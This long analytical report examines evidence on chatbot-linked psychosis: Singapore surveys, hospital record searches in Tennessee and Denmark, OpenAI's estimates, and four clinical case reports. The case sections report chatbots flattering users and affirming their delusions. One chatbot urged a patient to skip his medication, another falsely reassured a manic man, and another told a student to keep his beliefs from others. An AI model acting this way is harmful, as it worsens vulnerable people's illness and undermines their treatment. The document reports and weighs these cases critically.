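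Doctors are very likely asking patients about their AI use more often. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports on a 2026 article in *JAMA Psychiatry* that urges therapists to ask patients how they use AI. Patients also bring it up themselves. In AsiaOne's *Would you talk to an AI chatbot about your mental health?* (2026), the psychologist Annabelle Chow says that more of her clients have explored their concerns with a chatbot. Some have shown her the chat logs and asked for treatment based on them.

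A new name for an old kind of delusion can have a similar effect. A doctor who once wrote "believes the computer is sending him messages" may now write "AI psychosis" for much the same complaint. HealthHub's warning signs include a strong belief that the program is a sentient, living being. A family that reads the list may tell the doctor about a belief they would once have thought too odd or trivial to mention.

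Wider chatbot use is harder to account for because it changes patients' symptoms as well as their records. Suppose the 40 cases came from 400 patients who used chatbots, so one user in ten built the chatbot into the illness. If 600 of the next year's 1,000 patients use chatbots, the same proportion gives 60 cases. A doctor who reported an increase in chatbot-linked symptoms would be correct, even if all of these patients would have fallen ill without chatbots.

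The remaining possibility, and the one that worries people, is that chatbots are making more people psychotic. If they caused psychosis in 20 people who would otherwise have stayed well, the total would rise from 1,000 patients to 1,020, and chatbot-linked cases would rise from 40 to 60. The previous example also had 60 chatbot-linked cases, so only the total differs. But a total of about 1,000 commonly varies by 30 or so from year to year by chance, so nobody would notice the extra 20. A ministry could truthfully report no clear trend in its hospital figures and still miss harm on that scale.

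### How many people in Singapore confide in chatbots

Wider use is the easiest of these explanations to check, and AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, has published the most recent figures. It polled its audience from 15 May to 18 June 2026 and received 1,007 responses. 47% of respondents reported sometimes or often having symptoms or difficulty coping in the previous six months. In that group, 20% said they would talk to an AI chatbot about it, which put chatbots fourth, behind close friends (34%), a mental health professional (26%) and a spouse (21%). Among respondents who rarely or never struggled, 15% said they would.

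AsiaOne's headline says that one in five people in Singapore "already do", which overstates the result in two ways. The 20% applies only to respondents who struggle, and weighting the two groups by size gives about 17%, or one in six, for the whole sample. The reported answers are also about whom people would talk to, not whom they have talked to. AsiaOne's figures of 23% for women and 17% for men average 20%, so they probably also describe the respondents who struggle.

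People who chose to answer a news site's poll on mental health may not resemble the rest of the country. Even in a random sample of this size, the gap between 20% and 15% would be only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The gap is consistent with distressed people turning to chatbots more, but it cannot show whether chatbots made anyone's distress worse. The poll did not measure psychosis, and a single poll cannot show a trend.

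The Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, had a larger sample. *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the institute surveyed 3,713 citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and above in October and November 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, and 10.2% used them for emotional support or mental health. The 10.2% must be a share of chatbot users, because the same list has 81.2% using chatbots to search for information, and only 64% of all respondents use them at all. Bernama's *Most Singaporeans Turn To AI Chatbots For Tasks, Not Friendship* (2026) also presents the results as describing users. This means about 6.5% of the adults surveyed were using a chatbot for emotional support or mental health.

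In an earlier survey, 14% of respondents used AI for mental health support or therapy-like conversations, according to Human Resources Online. The polling company Milieu Insight surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 and above online in June 2025, according to Tech Edition's *80% of Singaporeans use AI daily but few trust it for finance* (2025).

In order of date, the three surveys give 14%, 6.5% and 17%. Emotional use of chatbots has probably grown, as Chow's experience suggests, but the surveys don't show by how much, because Milieu Insight included teenagers, the Institute of Policy Studies did not, and AsiaOne reported on whom people would talk to. The government is not measuring this use either. A week before its answer to He Ting Ru, the ministry told Parliament in *Use of AI Chatbots for Counselling and Mental Health Support* (2026) that tracking it was no longer practical.

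### Two American impressions

The American press has covered the subject for longer, but clinicians there still disagree about how many such patients they see. In January 2026 The New York Times published an enquiry by Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill, who had heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), from Becker's Behavioral Health, summarises it. The clinicians described some benefits, such as practising skills or having a non-judgemental sounding board, but their experiences were overwhelmingly negative. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, and some of them had no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with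 violent felonies in the previous year, and judged that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes.

Torous, by contrast, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients in his clinic after reading the news stories, but it never came. He said there was a general consensus in his field that people are not arriving at hospital saying "AI caused this".

The Times enquiry is good evidence that such patients exist in several parts of the United States and that more than a few clinicians worry about them, but it is poor evidence of how common they are. The country has tens of thousands of psychiatrists and many more therapists, and those who have seen a striking case are more likely to answer a reporter. Two out of 30 is a proportion, but the 30 were people facing violent felony charges who had been sent for psychiatric evaluation, a group very unlike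 the general population.

Torous's observation avoids that problem, since he was not picked for having a case. But he works in one medical centre, and his test relies on patients blaming AI themselves. It will miss most of those whom AI has affected, because patients who do not think they are ill are unlikely to offer a cause. If doctors instead ask every patient about chatbot use, they will find some whose use was incidental.

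The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a hundred clinicians each saw one or two cases, the total could make an alarming newspaper story even if a Boston clinic saw no wave. One psychologist seeing seven patients in a year is harder to reconcile with Torous's experience, and may reflect referrals, more thorough questioning or a real difference between the places. Neither account includes a comparable count from an earlier year, so neither can show a rise.

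### Data that would settle the trend

Clinicians at Vanderbilt also believed they were seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, and then searched their hospital's records, which covered 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). IMH could run a similar search from 2022 onwards. It would be cheap but would find only patients whose doctors had mentioned a chatbot in their notes, so it would have the same problem as the 4 and the 20.

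A better count would start with new patients. According to HealthHub, many people newly diagnosed with psychosis in Singapore receive support from the Early Psychosis Intervention Programme at IMH. Its staff could ask every new patient, and where possible a relative, whether the patient used a chatbot in the months before becoming ill, for how many hours, and whether the first odd beliefs came before or after any heavy use. They would have to record "no" as carefully as "yes", and publish the number of patients asked alongside the number of cases.

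If the number of cases rose but the proportion among patients asked stayed level, more questioning would probably explain the rise. If the proportion rose too, chatbots would be playing a part in more illnesses, and the dates of the first symptoms would help show whether chatbots were starting those illnesses. The programme would miss relapses like that of Chong's patient with schizophrenia, so IMH would need to ask people readmitted with a known illness the same questions.

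The number of patients asked limits what such a count could detect. If 1,000 patients were asked each year, a rise from 40 cases to 60 would be just about large enough to distinguish from chance. If only 100 were asked, the same rise would appear as 4 cases and then 6, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Singapore would probably need several years of figures.

The ministry does have a national mental health study under way. He Ting Ru also asked about this, noting that the last published study dated from 2016. In *Plans for Updated National Mental Health Studies across All Demographic Groups* (2026), the ministry confirmed the plan and promised details soon. A household survey is a poor way to count a rare illness. If one person in 10,000 had chatbot-linked psychosis, a survey of 6,000 people would most likely find none. But the survey could ask a large random sample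 how often they turn to chatbots when distressed. Repeating that question in the same words a few years later would give Singapore a measure of chatbot use that the existing polls cannot provide.

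## Counting cases in hospital records in Tennessee and Denmark

Singapore has no published count of patients with AI-linked psychosis, but researchers in the United States and Denmark have searched hospital records for them. In the larger search, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*) looked for patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They found 28 among the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, between December 2022 and April 2026, or 13 per 100,000.

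### How the Vanderbilt team searched

The team used a computer to search progress notes, which clinicians write when they see a patient, for AI-related keywords such as "ChatGPT", and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Zachary Bergson and Sarah Vassall then read the notes and discarded incidental matches. A computer cannot easily do this, because "AI" in a medical record can also stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve.

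That left 73 patients, whom they sorted into three groups:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", which the team defined as chatbot use that worsened psychosis;
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use;
- 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

The raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third researcher, Julia Sheffield, broke the ties.

This definition is narrower than the one the CNA story implies. Chong's consultant would probably have met it, but Sim's anxious patient would have met it only if Sim had diagnosed a psychotic disorder.

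"Worsened" is also a causal judgement, and the raters had to make it from clinicians' notes, without chat logs. A note such as "up all night with ChatGPT, increasingly paranoid" records only that two things happened together. A note on Sarma's patient with bipolar disorder might equally read "showering all day, increasingly manic", which wouldn't show that showering made the mania worse.

Of the 28 patients, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and eight had "unspecified psychosis", a label doctors often use when they cannot yet tell which illness a patient has. The other six had various diagnoses, including one of psychosis that doctors attributed to drugs or another substance.

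### First episodes and the comparison groups

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were having a first psychotic episode. That percentage alone does not show that people in a first episode are at special risk. If the hospital had treated 10,000 patients with psychosis, 6,000 of them in a first episode, then 17 cases among the 6,000 and 11 among the other 4,000 would be almost the same rate. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 had been in a first episode, their rate would be about six times that of the other patients.

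Bergson and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the whole hospital, so the other two groups have to stand in for it.

| | Chatbot-linked psychosis | Delusions about AI, no recorded use | Neutral chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Men | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| First psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |

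First episodes were much less common in both comparison groups. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one with the neutral group about 6 times in 1,000, and one at least as large as the gap with the other group about 3 times in 100. Age explains little of the gap with the neutral group, since the typical patient on both sides of that comparison was in his late twenties.

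Sheffield told Psychiatric News that psychosis is "confusing and odd" when it begins, and that people in that state are "hungry for answers" and so especially vulnerable to a chatbot that supplies them. In her account, the illness starts before the person turns to the chatbot, and the chatbot then makes it worse.

The way clinicians write notes could also explain this. A patient with long-standing schizophrenia may have dozens of appointments in three years, and a remark about asking a chatbot for recipes could come up at any of them. The team counted a patient as a first-episode case only if the chatbot came up during the first psychiatric presentation for psychosis. So the neutral group would contain few first episodes even if chatbots affected new and long-standing patients equally.

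The patients with delusions about AI make a fairer comparison, because their notes also describe psychotic symptoms. But which group a patient falls into depends on whether anyone found out about chatbot use. A clinician assessing a new patient usually takes a full history, and may learn that a man who believes an AI controls him has also spent his nights talking to one. If he were ten years into his illness, a busy clinician might note the delusion and not ask. This would leave long-standing patients out of the first group and make first episodes look more typical of it than they are.

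Everyone in all three groups had a psychotic disorder, so the comparison cannot show whether chatbot use raises the risk of developing one. To test that, researchers would have to compare the earlier chatbot use of people who had recently developed psychosis with that of similar people who had not.

### Eighteen amplifiers and three catalysts

The team also rated the chatbot's role in the 28 cases, using the categories of Flathers, Torous and Roux. They rated it an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), an object in six (21%), a catalyst in three (11%) and a coauthor in none. The remaining case fitted no category. The small number of catalyst cases agrees with Torous's impression that they are very rare.

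Seventeen patients were in a first episode, and the chatbot was a catalyst for only three. These counts are compatible because a chatbot that reinforces early, untreated symptoms is an amplifier even in a first episode.

The definition of a catalyst also excludes many people because it requires that the person was previously healthy. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did too, though some may have started medication only with that episode. Suppose a woman has taken antidepressants for years and becomes psychotic for the first time after a month of heavy chatbot use. She was not previously healthy, so a strict rater would not call the chatbot a catalyst, even if she would never have become psychotic without it.

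The count of three catalysts is also uncertain. The raters agreed on the role 83% of the time, which implies that they disagreed on about five of the 28 cases, more than the number of catalysts. Two people assigning the labels at random in the same proportions would agree almost half the time. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". That is fair if "real" means that clinicians see patients whose chatbot use seems to worsen their psychosis. That version's subtitle made a stronger claim, "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon", which the team dropped from the published title. Since 18 cases were classed as amplifiers and three as catalysts, most look like familiar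 illnesses that a chatbot may have aggravated.

### The release of GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 cases appear in notes written after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but acknowledge that their study design cannot establish causation.

About 57% of the search period fell after the release. If the 28 cases had been spread evenly over time, about 16 would have come after it. The actual number was 24, which chance does not easily explain. But chatbot use was also growing. If it was on average four times as common after the release as before, and the risk to each user stayed the same, about 24 of the cases would be expected after the release. The fourfold growth is an assumption, but a plausible one for a product that was new when the period began.

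Clinicians also had more reason to ask about chatbots once newspapers began running stories about them in 2025. Some of these patients may never have used GPT-4o. ChatGPT appears in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, so the other patients may have used another company's chatbot, or the clinician may not have written down which one they used. By October 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), so the last months of the search largely cover a different model.

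The evidence against GPT-4o would be stronger if cases per user rose when it was released and fell when GPT-5 replaced it. Testing this would require the date of each case, the model each patient used, the number of people using each model, and probably more than 28 cases.

### The Danish search

Østergaard led a similar search in Denmark. His group screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

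The records came from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They covered all 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than 10 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each word, mostly misspellings, suggested by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and resolved disagreements by discussion.

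The group counted a patient if a chatbot had potentially contributed to any psychiatric symptom, not only psychosis, for example by helping someone with an eating disorder count calories or by answering questions about suicide methods. Delusions formed the largest category, with 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Mania and several other categories had fewer than five patients each, and privacy rules prevented the group from giving exact numbers for these or describing individual cases.

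All 38 Danish patients amount to 70 per 100,000, but the right comparison for Vanderbilt is the 11 with delusions, who amount to 20 per 100,000. With so few cases, chance alone leaves a wide margin of error, roughly 10 to 36 per 100,000 for the Danish figure and 9 to 19 for Vanderbilt's, so the two results are compatible. They could still agree partly by accident, because the Danish study used a looser standard of harm ("potentially" contributed) but fewer search terms, and stopped ten months earlier.

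The Danish group also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. Vanderbilt's three categories do not separate out these uses. Østergaard still told Aarhus University that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and urged caution. He agrees that the records do not prove causation. His advice is reasonable even without that proof, but some patients would give up something useful by following it.

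Notes that mentioned chatbots became more frequent over the period. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write them. Like any count that depends on staff asking about chatbot use, the Danish trend may therefore partly reflect changes in how often they ask.

Both teams had reason to expect cases before they searched the records. Østergaard had proposed the hypothesis, and the Vanderbilt clinicians believed they were already seeing more such patients. A reader who expects harm is more likely to find it in an ambiguous note, and adding a second reader with the same expectation only partly guards against this.

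### If the notes miss most cases

Østergaard believes his group saw only "the tip of the iceberg", because they could find only cases that staff had written down. They very probably did miss some. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients in Germany, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. In the Danish records, only 126 of 53,974 patients (0.2%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot for any reason.

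If a quarter of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for their mental health, that would be about 13,500 people, and staff would have recorded fewer than one in 100 of them. The true gap is probably smaller. The surveys covered the general public in Germany and Britain and chatbot users in the United States, not Danish patients, and the Danish search began before ChatGPT existed. Staff are also more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to have made a patient ill than when it helped with an everyday task. But the comparison suggests that staff don't record most of their patients' chatbot use.

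A clinician may also know that a patient uses a chatbot but not what the patient discusses with it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes patients who did not disclose the content of their conversations. Such a patient could easily end up in Vanderbilt's neutral group or in no group.

A psychologist at Vanderbilt told The New York Times about seven patients in one year, Becker's Behavioral Health reported. If the team found all seven, they would make up a quarter of its 28 cases, although the search covered the whole hospital over more than three years. Either this psychologist sees an unusual share of such patients, or the count misses many of those whom colleagues saw.

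Nobody knows what share of cases clinicians recorded in their notes. If they recorded half, the true number at Vanderbilt would be 56, or 26 per 100,000 patients. If they recorded one in ten, it would be 280, or 130 per 100,000. Even at that rate, chatbot-linked psychosis would be rare among psychiatric patients, affecting about one in 770 over more than three years.

The count could also be too high. If the chatbot made no difference to half of the 28 patients, 14 genuine cases remain, or 6.5 per 100,000. Combining that correction with the one-in-ten assumption would give a rate of 65 per 100,000.

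People who never see a psychiatrist are missing from all these figures. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers some of them, using 185 reports from people who said that chatbot use had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. The reports often described delusional beliefs and intensive use. But the participants came forward because they had harm to report, and no one verified their accounts, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate.

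### Why these are not rates for Singapore

The Vanderbilt rate is per 100,000 mental health patients. Most people in the general population are not mental health patients and are much less likely to be psychotic. Multiplying the rate by Singapore's population of about six million would therefore give a meaningless result, whether roughly 800 cases (at 13 per 100,000) or nearly 8,000 (at 130).

The rate also doesn't carry over to Singapore's psychiatric patients, because it depends heavily on whom a hospital treats. Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients include people with much milder problems than psychosis. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the same 28 cases would be about 260 per 100,000 patients with psychosis. Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but only the 28 patients they counted had to meet that condition, not the 215,712 they divided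 by. A psychiatric hospital such as IMH, where a larger share of patients may be psychotic, could report a much higher rate than Vanderbilt even if chatbots affected patients in both places the same way.

Chatbot habits, drug use and access to care also differ between Tennessee and Singapore, and doctors may differ in how readily they write about chatbots. The Vanderbilt result is more useful to Singapore as an indication of scale, since it shows that a large American hospital could identify about eight cases a year when it looked for them.

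### OpenAI's weekly estimate

A much larger number comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. OpenAI's percentage is weekly, although Becker's Behavioral Health reports it as monthly.

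Bergson and colleagues' claim that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's evidence is hard to accept. Their 0.013% is less than a fifth of the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reports. It is close to OpenAI's 0.01% of messages, but a share of messages isn't comparable to a share of people, since one manic user may send hundreds of messages in a night. The periods also differ, because Vanderbilt's figure covers more than three years and OpenAI's covers one week.

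The two numbers did not match, and they also measured different things. Vanderbilt's patients had a diagnosis from a doctor, and two raters had looked for evidence that a chatbot made them worse. OpenAI counted users whose messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. A woman who stopped her medication, became psychotic and then asked ChatGPT about the voices she was hearing would count towards the 0.07% even if ChatGPT advised her to call her doctor.

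Many such users would exist even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mind. Girgis puts the lifetime risk of schizophrenia at about 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000 people, and OpenAI estimates that there are 70 such users per 100,000 in a given week. A lifetime risk and a weekly count are not directly comparable, but 70 per 100,000 is not obviously more than one would expect from ordinary illness among hundreds of millions of people.

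Some of the 70 are also likely to be false alarms. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 users are psychotic or manic, and the detection system catches 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, perhaps novelists or people joking with friends, that adds 30 false alarms. The system would then flag 70 users, 30 of whom are well, and miss 10 who are ill.

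OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but it does not seem to have published newer ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new figure for psychosis or mania. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described new safeguards concerned mainly with suicide, self-harm and violence, and also gave no new figure for psychosis or mania. If the percentage had not changed since October 2025, 0.07% of 900 million users would be 630,000 people a week.

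Neither count can show whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first, though chat logs sometimes could. Hospitals rarely have these logs, and OpenAI does not have its users' diagnoses. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that his group in San Francisco is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chatbot logs, which the researchers will compare with what they know of each patient's illness.

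## Four patients described in medical journals

The published accounts of Sim's and Chong's patients leave out most of the history that might show whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. Psychiatrists in North America and Europe have published four cases with more of that history. In three of these cases, the psychiatrists also read the patient's conversations with ChatGPT.

### A woman who searched for her dead brother

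The woman in *You're Not Crazy* was 26 and worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant (venlafaxine) and a stimulant (methylphenidate). She had never been psychotic or manic before. She had studied and worked with language models.

She started using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, when she was short of sleep after a long spell on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know whether he had created an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she gave ChatGPT more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online,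 and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. She improved on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night when she needed it. After seven days she no longer had delusions and went home. The doctors diagnosed "unspecified psychosis" and had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

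In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, who led the case report, says that the idea of reaching her brother came up only during the night of immersive use and that "there was no precursor". The chat log is good evidence for this, but it shows only when she first typed an idea, and she may have had it earlier. Her search for something she was "supposed to find" already suggests the idea of a message meant for her, and she had lost a lot of sleep before she began searching.

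After she went home, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it. Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days.

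She became ill again after resuming heavy use of ChatGPT, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep, so the relapse doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect. ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and his colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They take this as support for the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. They lean the other way on the first episode, because the logs convinced them that ChatGPT had helped to form her delusions. Judging by the logs, ChatGPT probably did shape what she believed, but it is much less clear whether she would have become psychotic that week without it.

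### A 19-year-old who skipped his tablets

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026) describes a young man who was psychotic before he began spending his evenings using a chatbot. His only earlier psychiatric problem was social anxiety. He had withdrawn from other people, believed that online media carried coded messages about a "mission", and avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve the messages. A team that specialises in first episodes of psychosis prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone.

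Six weeks later he had improved little and become more secretive. He got on well with a peer-support worker, who learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". When he raised doubts about his medication, Noah repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas argue that missed doses, which the chatbot Noah encouraged, probably contributed to the failure of the patient's treatment. They accept that his poor insight into his illness may have contributed too, and they do not blame Noah for the psychosis. Chong suspected much the same harm in his patient with schizophrenia. The evidence is thinner here than in the other three journal cases because Palaniyappan and Krishnadas quote none of Noah's replies and do not name the product.

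He and his parents agreed to let the team replace the tablets with a long-acting injection, given monthly after the first two doses. The team told him that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, without arguing about whether Noah was right, and spent four weekly sessions explaining how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users. He deleted his chat history, limited his chatbot use to short, supervised tasks and joined a group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

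The injections were a fair test of whether missed doses were the problem. If a drug fails as a tablet and works as an injection, the patient was probably not taking the tablets. His stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, which supports that explanation. But his chatbot use fell and his social life improved over the same months, and either change could have helped. Even a clear result would not show why he had skipped the tablets, since he already distrusted "chemicals". Deleting the chat history was sensible treatment, but it may have destroyed the best record of who first suggested skipping a dose.

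### A man who had taken mushrooms and other drugs

A man in his thirties came to a London emergency department with his partner and a friend after about a week of strange behaviour. Shah and Morrin (2026) report in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that the behaviour began after an event at which he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He was euphoric, his thoughts raced, and he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study his brain's link with AI. He had no psychiatric history, but he was under stress from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier.

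He gave his doctors a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT, which began after he took the drugs and ended while he was waiting for the doctors to detain him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it wrote that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This was false reassurance, because a manic person can ask what mania is. ChatGPT also gave some sensible advice, telling him to sleep, to keep his job until he had a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

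In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and cited the chatbot's advice as a reason. The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, took a sleeping tablet and had several kinds of therapy. The staff also wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he was mildly manic at first and stopped taking olanzapine, but recovered without it. He called his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

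Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, and the order of events supports this view. There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment, because he said so at the time and the transcript contains the advice. But he rejected olanzapine again weeks after the staff had restricted his access to ChatGPT, so he probably had other reasons too. He entered the same prompt into a different language model and received a suggestion to see a doctor.

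### A Danish student with no psychiatric history

Østergaard published the Danish student's case with Klaus Munkholm, the psychiatrist who treated the student. The student had used ChatGPT only for ordinary tasks until three months before he entered hospital, when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the newspaper Weekendavisen. He began writing to it far more, and over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to "the Herd", a secret resistance movement that had existed since the beginning of the universe. He thought it would predict the stock market to protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, connected them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He wrote to several politicians.

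As his behaviour became more erratic, his family stepped in and he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward, where staff once injected him with a sedative against his will. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies confirmed his delusions. He later admitted that he was psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. He never took the olanzapine his doctors prescribed. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, and after seven months he was well and had a full-time job.

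The hospital gave ChatGPT little attention at the time. About six months after his discharge, the man read in a Weekendavisen article about chatbots and delusions that the paper had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist. Munkholm then read the full log and realised how grandiose the delusions had been, which settled the diagnosis as a manic episode rather than another kind of short-lived psychosis.

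The chatbot is a more plausible catalyst in this case than in the other three. Bergson and colleagues assigned chatbots that role in only 3 of their 28 cases. The student had taken no drugs and had no relatives with mental illness. He did not have the reduced need for sleep typical of mania, so sleepless nights are a less likely explanation for him than for the American woman or the London man. But he was worried about an illness in the family, had injured his foot and was writing his master's thesis, and he was at an age when bipolar disorder often first appears.

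The man is certain that without ChatGPT "it would never have happened". Munkholm and Østergaard "fully agree", although they acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without it. Their agreement seems too strong, because Østergaard had been predicting such cases since 2023 and the patient came forward after reading about others. Neither fact makes them wrong, but a student who became manic after an equally intense month with ChatGPT and blamed his thesis would have had no reason to contact a newspaper.

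### Tests borrowed from drug safety

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient becomes manic after starting a medicine. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* (Park, 2026) reviews the evidence they use. They ask whether the symptoms began a plausible time after the first dose, worsen at higher doses, ease when the patient stops, and return when the patient restarts. Timing is the weakest of these tests and a return on restarting is the strongest. The evidence is unusually strong for the antibiotic clarithromycin. In 34 published cases, mania began about four days after the first dose, every patient recovered after stopping, and all five who restarted the drug became manic again.

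The same questions give much less tidy answers for the chatbot cases.

| | American woman | 19-year-old | London man | Danish student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did heavy use come before psychosis? | Probably, but after sleep loss | No | Unclear; drugs came before both | Apparently, by some weeks |
| Did symptoms grow with use? | Yes, over one night | Use grew while symptoms persisted | Both were intense in the same week | Yes, over about four weeks |
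| Did they ease when use fell? | Eased in hospital, with medication | Yes, with injections | Yes, with medication, sleep and no drugs | Eased after discharge; unclear when use fell |
| Did they return when use resumed? | Yes, with sleep loss and drug changes | No known return to heavy use | No known return to heavy use | No known return to heavy use |
| Main rival explanation | Sleep loss, stimulant, antidepressant | Existing psychosis | Psilocybin and other drugs | Stress, first episode of bipolar disorder |

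The dose test is weaker for chatbots than for medicines because chatbot users set their own dose. A doctor usually sets the dose of a steroid, so if patients on higher doses have more psychiatric reactions, it is reasonable to suspect the steroid. But if a chatbot user writes 50 messages on Monday and 500 on Friday, and is much more deluded by Friday, the extra messages may have either worsened his delusion or resulted from it.

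Recovery is also hard to interpret. Park notes that manic episodes can end on their own and that doctors often change the treatment when they stop the suspect drug. Both problems apply here. The Danish student is a partial exception because he recovered without an antipsychotic, so medication probably contributed little. His improvement would be some evidence of ChatGPT's role if it had closely followed his last long session, but the account of his recovery does not record when he stopped, and he was still writing to ChatGPT in hospital.

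Only the American woman is known to have relapsed after resuming heavy use of ChatGPT. She had also changed her medication, resuming a stimulant at the same time as ChatGPT, so her relapse does not establish which of them mattered. The stimulant could well have contributed. Park cites a Swedish study in which adults with bipolar disorder who took no mood stabiliser had about seven times their usual risk of mania in their first three months on methylphenidate. Later studies have not consistently confirmed this, and nobody has established that the woman has bipolar disorder.

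Doctors sometimes turn such judgements into a score. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* applies the standard Naranjo scale to a patient who became psychotic on an antibiotic. The case scored 4, a "possible" drug reaction. If the doctors had been able to rule out his other medicines, it would have scored 7, or "probable". A score for the chatbot's role in the woman's or the London man's psychosis would also depend on how much weight the scorer gave to her stimulant or his mushrooms.

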